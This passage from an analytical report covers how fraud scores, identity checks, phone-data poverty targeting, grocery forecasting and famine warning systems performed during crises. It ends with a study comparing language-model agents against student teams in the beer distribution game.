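Only 6% of the flagged claims were known or suspected fraud at that date. The upper limit of 45% assumes that everyone who never verified committed fraud. But many claimants who had not responded or had failed the check were later confirmed as legitimate, and the number verified rose from 409,000 in February 2021 to at least 600,000 a year later. So around 190,000 legitimate claimants had probably not cleared the check about six weeks after EDD stopped their payments.

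Even a precision of 6% would be far above the one fraudulent claim in 500 that EDD's staff had found by hand. The comparison is loose because staff mostly looked at mismatched records, while the contractor looked at claims from a period of heavy fraud. Still, the scores may well have been better at identifying fraud than the process they supplemented. But they did more damage in a single step because EDD acted on all of them at once.

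### How much fraud had already passed

EDD's main defence, which good evidence supports, is that it faced criminal attacks on a scale no state had prepared for. The Auditor found that EDD had paid about $10.4 billion between March and December 2020 on some 597,000 claims from people whose identities it could not confirm, out of $111 billion in total benefits. EDD estimated that $810 million had gone to roughly 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of prisoners. More than 1,700 claims came from one address. Other states had the same problem. The US Labor Department's inspector general estimated that four states paid $9.9 billion on more than a million likely fraudulent claims between April and October 2020, according to Biometric Update.

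In its reply to the Auditor, EDD blamed the weak safeguards in the federal programme and what it considered inadequate help from the federal government. The Auditor accepted that the attacks were serious but did not accept that EDD could have done little about them. The Labor Department had warned states in April and May about fraud. Thirty-five states were checking claims against prison records as early as 2016, but EDD did no such checks. Until late July 2020, two employees were responsible for reading daily lists of suspicious claims, often more than a thousand a day, and stopping each payment by hand.

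The fraud scores came too late to prevent most of the loss. EDD had already paid $19.5 billion to the 1.2 million people whose identities it questioned that winter. It had taken a simpler measure earlier, in September 2020, when it stopped automatically backdating PUA claims. This removed the large first payment, and new PUA claims fell sharply. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) credits the change with stopping more than 980,000 potentially fraudulent claims. The Auditor could not establish that the change caused the fall, but the timing fits and the change targeted the payment that had attracted criminals. It also burdened honest claimants less than a suspension, since they could still request the earlier weeks separately.

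Estimates of total fraud depend heavily on how the estimator treats people who did not respond. In early 2021 EDD reported that at least 10% and possibly 27% of benefits had gone to fraud. Adding the $19.5 billion to the $10.4 billion and dividing by EDD's total payments of $112 billion gives about the upper figure. If EDD calculated it this way, it counted every questioned claim as fraud, including those of hundreds of thousands of people who later proved their identities.

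A year later the state's estimate was $20 billion, 94% of it in PUA. The remaining $1.3 billion was in California's regular programme, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks even that is much too high, because EDD counted claims as fraudulent when people failed to confirm their identity. Using the findings of the governor's team, the office suggests that fraud there might have been as low as $100 million out of $35 billion. So a fraud-scoring tool that finds real criminals in PUA may find very few in a programme where fraud is rare.

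### Policy, staffing and law

The scores wrongly marked at least 600,000 legitimate claims as suspicious, but it was EDD that chose to stop payments before asking for proof. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that EDD could have given people 30 days' notice first. At EDD's average benefit of about $282 a week, before federal supplements, four more weeks of payments would have cost about $560 million for the 500,000 unverified claimants and delivered about $680 million to the 600,000 legitimate ones. Both sums are too high to the extent that people had found work or used up their entitlement, but they suggest that giving notice would have been reasonable even if every unverified claimant was a fraudster.

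The Auditor also found that EDD had not assessed how well any of its fraud tools worked, although state law required periodic reviews. Some claimants who had passed the ID.me check had to verify their identity again because another tool had flagged them. That tool flagged 352 claims on one day in November 2020, and EDD had not examined whether the second check found any fraud that ID.me had missed.

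Paperwork probably did more harm than the fraud scores. During the pandemic EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because it had not received or processed documents in time. Almost all were identity documents. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened post, and fewer than 1% of people who phoned the call centres reached staff. State law allowed EDD to reject claims on these procedural grounds without a fraud score. About 200,000 claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of cases. EDD reported only 705,000 denials to the legislature over the same period because it left out the procedural ones.

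Bank of America's conduct also shows that a crude conventional filter can do the same kind of damage as a score. From autumn 2020 to mid-2021, separately from the freezes that EDD had ordered, the bank used its own fraud filter, which automatically froze accounts based on a simple set of flags. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announcement *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes people waiting on hold for hours every day for weeks. The bank often sent them back to EDD, which it knew could not cope. The CFPB concluded that the bank had broken the law by replacing reasonable investigations with the filter, and ordered it to compensate those affected.

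After the worst of the emergency, the California Employment Development Department (EDD) continued to suspend claims before verifying them. In January 2022 it announced that it had suspended 345,000 disability insurance claims and about 27,000 suspicious registrations by medical providers. It believed that most were fraudulent and promised to clear legitimate claims quickly. In his budget that month, the governor asked for money to continue the Thomson Reuters scoring. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommended refusing it, citing the harm to legitimate claimants, the end of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), and the automated identity checks that were by then in place.

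### Automated identity checks in other states

An identity check, unlike a fraud score, tests only whether the applicant is the person named on the claim. ID.me's face matching was the most prominent example in US unemployment insurance, and it probably helped California. The Legislative Analyst's Office credits it with reducing the number of claims that needed slow manual review and with blocking people who used stolen identities. EDD says it stops 30% of identity fraud at the start of the process, but this is harder to evaluate because an honest person who abandons the check can look like a deterred fraudster.

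Between 10% and 15% of applicants could not get through ID.me's automated identity check and had to join a video call with an employee, Insurance Journal (2022) reported from a congressional investigation. In April 2021, the average wait for those calls exceeded four hours in 14 of 25 states, according to ID.me data reported by Technical.ly. The average was about six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota, but about six minutes in New Jersey. New Jersey also used another company that let people verify their identity in person, which may have shortened the waits, although demand and staffing could have differed too.

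The face-matching software determined how many honest people had to make a video call, ID.me had too few employees to answer the calls, and state agencies decided whether applicants had another way to prove who they were. In the press release *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis accused the company of overstating its capacity to the federal tax agency. Agencies that buy such a service for a crisis need to know how many video calls it can handle at peak demand, which an average from a quiet month would not show.

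ID.me also influenced estimates of the fraud it was selling protection against. In June 2021, its chief executive put national losses from fraudulent unemployment claims at over $400 billion. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the Labor Department's inspector general found $45.7 billion in potential fraud. Total fraud could be higher than the inspector general's figure, but an agency should not base the strictness of its checks on a supplier's estimate.

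These tools remained in wide use after the pandemic programmes ended. In 2023, 24 of 53 state workforce agencies told the inspector general that they used a contractor with facial recognition, according to MeriTalk. The inspector general's office had urgently warned the Labor Department that using these contractors risked unequal access to benefits and the security of people's facial data (Hantz, 2023, *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service*). Taylor (2024), a senior ID.me manager, told Congress in *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses* that the company had 40 state agencies in 30 states as customers, a total not limited to unemployment insurance. According to EPIC, Thomson Reuters has offered its fraud-detection product to agencies in at least 42 states, though not all of them necessarily bought it. Under most contracts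 the company keeps control of the source code and data, so agencies depend on their supplier for a stress test as much as banks that buy their systems do.

### The UK model and the US food-benefit lapse of 2025

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions introduced its machine-learning model for Universal Credit advances after claims surged in spring 2020, so that shock did not test the model. An advance is a loan against a first benefit payment, and people who ask for one usually need money immediately.

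The published concerns are mainly about fairness. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reported that the department had limited ability to test whether the model affected some groups unfairly. The department's fairness analysis of February 2024 found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department considered it reasonable to keep using the model, pointing out that a member of staff makes the final decision. Staff review offers some protection in normal times, but California's staff were also supposed to review doubtful claims, and they received twelve times as many as they could process. Differences between groups would also matter more in a shock that changed who applies.

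The lapse in US food assistance in November 2025 is a poor test of fraud scoring, because a fraud score would not have affected whether an eligible household received its money on time. About 42 million people were due payments under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. Payments were late because Congress had not passed a budget and the administration at first declined to use a reserve fund. After courts intervened, federal officials warned that some states might need weeks or even months to adjust their systems for partial payments. The causes were a lack of funding, a legal dispute and conventional payment software.

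### Missing comparisons and missing claimants

EDD applied the scores to all the earlier claims at once, which left no comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much fraud the scores prevented beyond what ID.me, the end of backdating and the expiry of the federal programmes would have prevented anyway. EDD could have kept paying a random group of flagged claimants while asking them for proof, then compared the results with those of claimants whose payments it stopped. To estimate how much fraud the scores missed, it could have investigated a random sample of 2,000 unflagged claims, enough to measure the fraudulent share to within about two percentage points. Staff were processing that many claims by hand each day at the start of the pandemic, though a fraud investigation takes longer than a document check.

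The number of people wrongly cut off is also uncertain, because EDD learned that a claimant was legitimate only if the person came back and proved it. According to the Auditor, EDD treated a lack of response as evidence that it had deterred fraud. The same reasoning appears in the February 2021 letter on the frozen debit cards. About 16,000 of the 350,000 people had confirmed their identity, and the letter describes the other 334,000 as suspected fraudsters, although the consultant had rated 72,000 of the accounts as low risk.

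Honest people can have ordinary reasons for not replying. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, while others may have given up after trying to send documents. Some may have found work. EDD could not say how much it had failed to pay eligible people during the suspensions, because claimants must confirm their eligibility for each week and many had stopped doing so.

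The number of wrongful paperwork disqualifications is very uncertain. Only about 156,000 people won their appeals. If the 78% success rate had held for all 3.4 million disqualified claims, about 2.7 million disqualifications would have been wrong, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The fraud scores have no success rate to extrapolate from. To estimate how often they were wrong, EDD would have had to pick a few hundred of the 454,000 people who never opened its email and find them by phone, by post or through a former employer.

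## Field evaluation: choosing who receives emergency cash

In Togo, researchers surveyed people whether or not an automated system would have chosen them for emergency aid, which nobody did in California. Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, and its government launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020. A payment record covers only those who were paid. A survey that also reaches everyone else makes it possible to calculate the exclusion error:

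exclusion error = eligible people refused ÷ all eligible people

Togo's Novissi program first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, where a lockdown had stopped many of them from working. About 510,000 people received a little over $20 a month for up to three months. The government had no register of household incomes, so it took people's occupations from a voter registry updated in late 2019. In autumn 2020 it wanted to reach the poorest people in rural areas, but the registry had no data on wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government build a method for finding them, then evaluated it themselves in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

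### From satellite images to mobile payments

The researchers started with published estimates of wealth for every 2.4 km square of Togo. These came from a model that estimates wealth from satellite images, and its developers had fitted it to household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers then took the population-weighted average for each canton, the country's smallest administrative unit, and the government limited the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.

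In September 2020 Togo's statistics agency phoned a sample of mobile subscribers who appeared to live in those cantons. About 35% of the numbers led to a completed interview, and 8,915 interviews were usable. Measuring a household's consumption takes hours in person and was not feasible by phone, so the researchers used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a few facts about a household, such as its possessions. They had fitted the formula to an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019, in which it explained about 48% of the variation in consumption.

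Both of Togo's mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money. The researchers used these to calculate around 1,000 measures for each subscriber, including the number of contacts, the share of calls made at night and the size of money transfers. They trained a model on these measures to predict scores on the proxy means test, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual scores. A version that used only the places where people made calls reached 0.35, which means that much of what the model had learned was geography.

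Applicants answered five questions on a basic phone. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered, and those with the lowest predicted consumption qualified. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), they received five monthly payments by mobile money.

### Errors compared with the alternatives

To estimate the errors, Aiken and colleagues split the phone survey into ten parts and scored each part with a model fitted to the other nine. They then simulated paying the poorest 29% according to each method. They repeated the exercise for a hypothetical national programme, using the 4,171 households in the older survey that they could match to phone records. That survey had measured consumption directly. The table gives the exclusion errors.

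| Method | Feasible in 2020? | Rural programme | Imaginary national programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | Yes | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | Yes | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | Yes | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers first | Yes | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | Yes | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | Yes | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household possessions | No | 70% | 46% |
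| Proxy means test for every household | No | Not measured | 37% |

If 290 payments were meant for the poorest 290 of 1,000 people, the phone model used in the rural programme would reach 136 of them, compared with 113 if officials chose whole prefectures and 87 if they drew lots. The phone model's other 154 payments would go to people outside that group, but most of them would probably be poor too, since about three-quarters of the people surveyed fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

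With an advantage of eight percentage points, about 4,800 more of the government's 60,000 planned payments would go to the poorest people. But in the national simulation, the phone model beat canton targeting by only two points, a gap that could be due to chance.

The phone model was the most accurate of the options that officials actually considered, but it ranks much lower when other methods are included. A proxy means test for every household would have made far fewer errors nationally, but it required a register of all households, which Togo did not have and could not build during a pandemic. The 37% figure for that test is also a best case, because the researchers fitted and evaluated the test on the same survey, although they scored each household with a version fitted to the others.

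They did not consider a rule that paid farm workers first. This rule did slightly better than the phone model nationally and came within six points of it in the rural programme, using only the occupations in the voter registry and older survey data showing that farm workers were the poorest group. An agency that commissions a learned system for a crisis should compare it with a rule this simple, because the rule is easier to explain and harder to break.

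Cost can also change the ranking of the methods. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared them in Bangladesh. They surveyed 5,000 households as part of a programme that chose 22,000 of 106,000 households for payments of $300. The proxy means test was the most accurate there too, but phone data became better value when a programme had to screen many households for each dollar it gave away.

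A rough calculation for Togo shows why. The rural programme had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants. Interviewing them all would have cost about $617,000, or 15% of the budget, at $4 a household, a published estimate for a proxy means test. For every 1,000 payments an agency could make using the phone method, it could afford about 846 using interviews. At the national error rates, 533 payments would reach the poorest with interviews and 500 with the phone method. If the budget were half as large, the interview figure would fall to 436, while the phone figure would stay at 500. The calculation leaves out the months that interviewing would take.

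Aiken and colleagues put a value on better targeting with a standard formula for total welfare:

welfare = sum of (consumption + payment)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

The researchers set ρ, which measures how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person, at 3, so an extra dollar counts eight times as much for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $2. On this measure, phone targeting did best in the rural programme. In the national simulation, its best result was about the same as that of geographic targeting.

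### Lasting poverty and sudden loss

Giving priority to informal workers did worse than choosing recipients at random, but the government had introduced that rule to help people who had lost their work, and the evaluation did not measure job loss. A hairdresser whose salon closes still has the same radio, motorcycle and number of children a month later, so the proxy means test would give her nearly the same score as before. A phone model trained to predict that score would learn to do the same.

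World Bank researchers describe how this problem affects estimates of national poverty rates. Housing, possessions, education and household size barely change when living standards suddenly fall, so a model that relies on them predicts no change in poverty. More sophisticated algorithms fail in the same way. The Togo results are good evidence that a learned system can find people in lasting poverty during a crisis, but weak evidence on whether it can find people the crisis has just made poor.

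Phone records might help with that second task, since people change how they call, travel and spend within days of a shock. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model on changes in phone use to find the people whose consumption fell most. Training this model would require data on what the same people consumed before and after a shock, and a survey begun after the shock cannot measure what they consumed before it.

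### Where poor people dropped out

The model's errors were only one reason poor people in the 100 cantons received no cash. An estimated 35% to 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and about 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Among the poorest people who had a voter card and registered, the model correctly selected 61%, compared with 47% for everyone surveyed.

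Multiplying these rates suggests that Novissi paid between 15% and 18% of the poorest registered voters in the area. A perfect model would have raised that to between 25% and 29%. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different sources. It is also probably too high, since 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent outgoing calls or texts, for which the model had no score. More radio advertising or a simpler registration form might have helped as much as a better algorithm.

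The evidence on fairness has a similar gap. The researchers found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but they could check this only for households with phone records. In the 2018–19 survey, 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. People could register several SIM cards through one shared phone, which helped some who didn't own one. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that phone-based predictions in Togo were more accurate in some regions than in others.

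### How quickly poverty predictions age

The researchers surveyed people weeks before the rural programme began, so the model's training data were almost as recent as possible. To test the effect of using older data, Aiken and colleagues trained another model on the 2018–19 survey and used it to choose among people interviewed in 2020. The share of payments that went to the poorest 29% fell by five to seven percentage points, which would have erased most of the eight-point advantage over choosing whole prefectures. Some of the fall may have been due to differences in the two surveys' methods and the areas they covered.

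A system using phone records from 2019 could not have scored the owners of about 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey, because those numbers had not been on the network in 2019.

Conventional household registers also go out of date. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) followed proxy means tests in four African countries over ten years. Exclusion and inclusion errors averaged 42.4% with current data and rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Most programmes update every five to eight years, by which time errors would be around 51% to 56%.

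The researchers separated two causes. A household's recorded facts may be out of date, for instance because a child has left home, or the relation between those facts and poverty may have changed (a form of distribution shift). Outdated facts did about three times as much damage, so refitting the formula without visiting households again would solve the smaller part of the problem. Taking survey costs into account, they recommend updating both the household data and the formula every one to three years.

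In the national simulation for Togo, the proxy means test was 13 points better than the phone model. If the yearly decline of 1.7 points roughly held there, a freshly trained phone model would catch up with a full register in seven or eight years. A recession or pandemic could shorten this considerably, but the yearly average does not show by how much.

In *Time Is (Not) Money*, Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) used survey answers and phone records for 505 people in Haiti from before the pandemic and again from early 2021. They trained a model on the earlier records to predict an index of possessions. The correlation between its predictions and the index was 0.44 before the pandemic and 0.37 in early 2021. People may have called and travelled differently during the pandemic, and more of them were using messaging apps, which hide much of the traffic the model relied on.

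Retraining may not have fixed this. According to the paper's abstract, the old model was 15% to 30% worse than one trained on the new survey, but in the results table the new model did worse, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.37 for the old one. With only 505 people, this difference could easily be chance. If the table is right, phone records had become less informative about wealth, and an agency could not have recovered the old accuracy by refitting the model to them.

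Choosing between models is hard for the same reason. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes an international competition to estimate poverty from incomplete surveys. How well a model performed within one year was a poor guide to how well it performed in another. An agency preparing for a shock should therefore test its models on data from a later year than the training data.

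### People without phones

Phone ownership had the largest measured effect in Afghanistan. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) studied 80 poor villages where the government had already chosen "ultra-poor" households for an anti-poverty programme, using rankings by villagers and a follow-up visit. They treated those choices as correct and measured how well other methods reproduced them. Among the 535 households with matching phone records, selection by phone data missed 58% of ultra-poor households, compared with 55% for consumption, 51% for an index of possessions and 73% for random selection.

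Even the standard measures of poverty identified different households as poor. Fewer than half of the households the programme classed as ultra-poor were also among the poorest by consumption or by possessions. An exclusion error of 50% can therefore reflect differing definitions of poverty as well as failure to find poor households. Combining all three sources gave better results than using any one or two of them.

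The researchers then added households without phones. They measured performance by the chance that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, for which guessing scores 0.50. The phone method's score depended on a rule, which officials would write by hand, for when to help households without phones. If the programme helped them first, the phone method scored 0.68, close to consumption at 0.70 and possessions at 0.72. If it helped them last, the phone method was barely better than guessing.

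Giving priority to households without phones worked because poorer families were less likely to own one. The rule would work less well where that link is weak or where people can hide a phone to qualify. Novissi also could not have used it without another way to pay people, since all the money went through mobile accounts. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that they may miss the most marginalised people where phone ownership is low.

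### Consent, gaming and opacity

Phone records are sensitive even without the content of calls. In Togo they can include a person's location and, as *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) explains, the mobile money balances of both parties to a transfer. Aiken and colleagues obtained consent from the people they interviewed by phone and replaced phone numbers with codes. But they used the model to estimate the wealth of every subscriber on the network, most of whom had never taken part in the survey. The researchers acknowledge that it is often possible to identify some people in coded records.

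Agencies could ask everyone for consent first, and the available figures suggest that few would refuse. In the Afghan villages, 99% of households with a phone gave their number and agreed to the use of their records. In Haiti, the researchers had phone numbers for 2,869 people, of whom 167 refused to take part and another 661 had active numbers but could not be reached. People might answer more readily if they were offered money. Asking in person would cost about as much as a proxy means test, which would remove the main saving, but asking by phone would still be much cheaper.

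People who learned which phone habits lowered their score could change those habits. Aiken and colleagues note in the Afghan study that people have also manipulated conventional eligibility tests, and that a complicated model makes it harder to work out what to change. That complexity also makes it hard for refused applicants to understand or challenge the decision.

The Togo results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a clearer rule. Selecting the people who spent least on calls and texts would have been easy to explain but also easy to game, and its exclusion error in the rural programme was 68%, compared with 53% for machine learning. Paying farm workers first was just as easy to explain and had an error of 59%. An agency that wanted people to be able to challenge its decisions could therefore have used the farm worker rule and kept most of the opaque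 model's accuracy. Neither evaluation measured gaming, which seems more likely in a permanent programme than in one that lasts a few months.

### Cash after hurricanes and floods

GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with Togo's government on the rural programme, has since used AI to choose places for disaster aid in the United States. GiveDirectly says that after a 2022 hurricane, it used a Google machine-learning model called SKAI to measure damage by comparing aerial photographs from before and after the storm. A second tool then combined the damage estimates with poverty data for small census areas.

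After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024, the charity used a Google tool to find poor areas with heavy damage. Claims Journal's *Program Uses AI to Send Cash Payments to 1,000 Households* (2024) reports that the charity invited people in those areas through a smartphone app for managing food assistance and other benefits. It sent the invitations on a Tuesday and planned to pay people $1,000 each that Friday. Most people who use such an app have already shown a government agency that their income is low, so few payments were likely to go to the well-off. The greater risk was missing poor families who did not use the app or had lost power and signal in the storm.

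The Family Economic Policy Lab (2025) at Appalachian State University evaluated the Helene programme in North Carolina, which reached 2,101 households in two rounds. According to GiveDirectly's summary, recipients described the early payments as "lifesaving" and payments about nine months after the storm as "stabilizing". The evaluators surveyed and interviewed participants. This method is suitable for learning how the money helped them, but it cannot measure exclusion error, because families whom the damage map or the app had missed were not participants.

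Flood forecasts allow aid to arrive before the damage is done. GiveDirectly sent money to people in Mozambique days before predicted floods. In an earlier pilot in Nigeria, it had paid survivors weeks after the flooding. A case study on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, describes a later project that uses Google's flood predictions in Nigeria and Bangladesh. Families who are paid early can move their animals or buy food while the roads are open. But the charity must choose villages before anyone can check the forecast, so some of the money may go to places that stay dry while a village downstream floods without help.

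## Food supply: records of disruption and simulated supply chains

Emergency cash helps families eat only if shops have food to sell. In March 2020, panic buying emptied shelves, and models that grocery companies used to forecast demand and track stock went wrong within days. Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, said a rise in bulk orders broke one client's inventory predictions, according to *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*.

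### Grocery models in the panic of 2020

Instacart, a US company whose workers pick and deliver groceries from supermarkets, gave a more detailed account. Its machine-learning model estimates the chance that an item is on the shelf in a particular shop, and the app suggests choosing a replacement if the chance is low. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of the model's accuracy began falling in mid-March and dropped from 93% to 61%.

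Instacart also recorded a drop of nearly 30% in how often ordered items were found, while the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month. The drop in found items is close in size to the fall in the model's accuracy, which suggests that the model was predicting nearly everything to be in stock. Such predictions are right about as often as items are in stock, so accuracy falls as shelves empty.

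The engineers' main repair was to use more recent data. They had been fitting the model to several weeks of records in which workers marked items as found or not found, and they cut this to ten days at most. If a panic began five days ago, those days make up 18% of a four-week window but half of a ten-day one. However, the shorter window gives a smaller sample. An item that customers order every third day appears about nine times in four weeks but only three times in ten days, so the shorter window works better for toilet paper than for a spice that few people buy.

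They also ran the model on fresh inputs every hour instead of every three. This helped with shelves that emptied between updates, though it did not change what the model had learned.

By June the accuracy measure was back to about 85%. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the repair, because any restocking by the shops would have made the old model more accurate too. Running the old and new versions on the same orders would have separated the two effects. Instacart later wrote that the design it used during the pandemic struggled to keep up with changing stock, and eventually replaced it with a model that makes predictions in real time.

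Instacart learned within hours whether an item had been on the shelf. A supermarket's demand model gets worse feedback, because sales records show what customers bought, not what they wanted to buy. Suppose a shop normally sells 40 packs of pasta a day and has 60 in stock when a panic starts and customers want 200. It records 60 sales that day and none the next, when the shelf is empty. A model refitted every night would estimate that demand had risen by half and then fallen to zero. In a panic, nightly retraining could make the orders worse unless the retailer excludes the hours when the shelf was empty.

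Shops also limited customers' purchases of items such as toilet paper and flour. Limits spread the stock over more households, but they also make recorded sales depend partly on the limit.

A grocer can also override the model by hand. A buyer who hears on Monday that schools will close on Thursday can raise orders before the sales data change. But a chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products has 10 million forecasts, so its staff could only override whole categories. They also have to decide when to return to the automatic forecasts, which by then may reflect several weeks of distorted sales.

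### Famine warning when the data stop

Instacart's data kept arriving throughout the panic, but hunger forecasters lost a major source of theirs in January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid and the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) went offline. The United States set up the network in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger six months or more ahead. In 2024, US officials used its forecasts to help choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

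Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* puts the FEWS NET outage at five months and NPR at six, while the network itself called it "a brief pause". The website returned in late June 2025, but Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* described a gradual restart, and the network said that full geographic coverage would take some more months. Other humanitarian data programmes were disrupted and dismantled at the same time, according to the Feinstein International Center's *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention*.

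The network has been unreliable since. In 2026 the State Department ordered it to stop publishing reports on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, then lifted the order in September. In late November Reuters reported that more than half the field workers would lose their jobs by year's end and that the December update, one of three a year, would not appear. The State Department denied any plan to close the network and said its work was funded through April 2027.

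The main alternative is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system that grades areas by the severity of hunger. It depends more on the cooperation of governments, some of which don't want a famine declared, so it is weakest in some of the places where warnings matter most. Michigan Public (2025) reported, for example, that Sudan's government had stopped cooperating with the IPC the year before.

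If the surveys stop, a machine-learning model such as the one behind the World Food Programme's HungerMap can fill part of the gap, because satellites still record rainfall and the model can still produce a map. But without new surveys, nobody can check the map or refit the model, and the longer this lasts, the more likely the relation between the inputs and hunger is to have changed.

Cuts in aid are an obvious cause of such a change. Suppose that a drought leaves 40% of a district's people short of food and that aid normally reaches half of them. Surveys then find 20% going hungry, and a model trained on those surveys without data on aid predicts 20% for a drought of this size. If aid falls to a fifth of its old level, 36% go hungry, but the model still predicts 20%. Some real cuts have been about this large. The World Food Programme used to feed about 2 million Somalis a month with American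 help, and NPR reports that it now feeds 350,000, on half rations. The Center for Global Development notes that the agency's worldwide funding in 2025 was 34% below its 2024 level.

Missing surveys also bias the sample. Survey teams withdraw from places that are dangerous or where the authorities keep them out, and hunger there is often severe. A model refitted to the remaining surveys learns mainly from safer districts.

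### Validating forecasts of slow and sudden crises

Evaluators need to test a hunger forecast on surveys more recent than any used to train the model. Hunger in a district changes little from one month to the next, so a model trained on data from March and May can estimate April's level without capturing anything about the causes of hunger.

A high accuracy score can be misleading when few districts change. Suppose that five of 100 districts fall into emergency over six months and the rest stay the same. A forecast of no change would be right about 95 districts but miss all five emergencies. Evaluators should therefore compare a model with this simple forecast and report separately on the districts that got worse. Even then, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if aid arrives in time to prevent the hunger.

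Slow crises are easier to forecast because their causes show up in the data months earlier. Somalia's current emergency followed several years of drought and failed rainy seasons, which satellites can observe. In Yemen, by contrast, fighting resumed in July 2026 and soon produced siege-like conditions around the city of Taiz. A model that receives reports of fighting could raise its estimate for Taiz within days, but the data available in January would have given little basis for doing so. For sudden crises, testing how quickly a model's estimate responds is more useful than testing its accuracy six months ahead.

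The energy and supply shock of 2026 had both fast and slow effects. In November the UN's food agencies expected hunger to worsen in 16 countries over the next six months, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East*. Diesel and sorghum prices in Sudan had both more than doubled in a year, which a model that uses market prices would reflect quickly. Fertiliser shipments from the Gulf had largely stopped, which reduces food supplies only after the next harvest. Drought linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, was affecting up to 70% of cropland in one of Sudan's main farming states, and the civil war continued. Past data include few cases where all these causes occurred together, so a model has to add up effects it learned separately.

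In Yemen, for example, such estimates are hard to check afterwards. Analysts counted 1.8 million people facing emergency levels of hunger in government-held areas, up from 1.6 million in their previous analysis, and a modeller could compare predictions with both figures. Areas under Houthi control have no recent assessment, and the last nationwide projection ran only to February, the month the Middle East conflict began.

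### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game lets researchers give the same shortage to different sets of managers on a small scale and compare them, which they cannot do in a real shock. Jay Forrester developed it at MIT around 1960, and business schools still use it. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and the other players decide how many to order from the next firm up the chain. Orders take a week to arrive, and deliveries take another two. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the main experiments, each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

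*Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes the standard opening, in which customers want four cases of beer a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. If each firm wants its stock, including beer on its way, to equal the last order it received, the retailer responds to the first request for eight cases by ordering 12, eight to replace what it sold and four to raise its stock. The wholesaler, whose orders have risen from four to 12, follows the same rule and orders 20.

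| | Normal order | First order after the rise | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Factory | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Customer demand has doubled, but the factory brews 17 times its usual amount and then stops. Swings in orders grow at each step up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Longer delays make the swings larger, because a firm that waits longer for deliveries needs more stock. If each firm wanted three weeks' worth of stock instead of one, the factory's first order would be 1,028 cases.

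Players often make the problem worse by forgetting the beer already on its way. A retailer that is four cases short may order four extra in each of the three weeks before the first delivery arrives, and receive 12 extra cases in total.

### Language models against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to copies of the same LLM. Each week every agent received a description of its costs, stock and incoming orders and replied with the quantity to order. In separate tests, the researchers capped each agent's spending and added a coordinating agent that told every firm what customers were currently buying. They compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The table gives total costs in dollars over 20 weeks, averaged over repeated runs for the models.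 The median for the students is calculated from individual team results.

| Players | No help | Spending cap | Shared customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | 678 |
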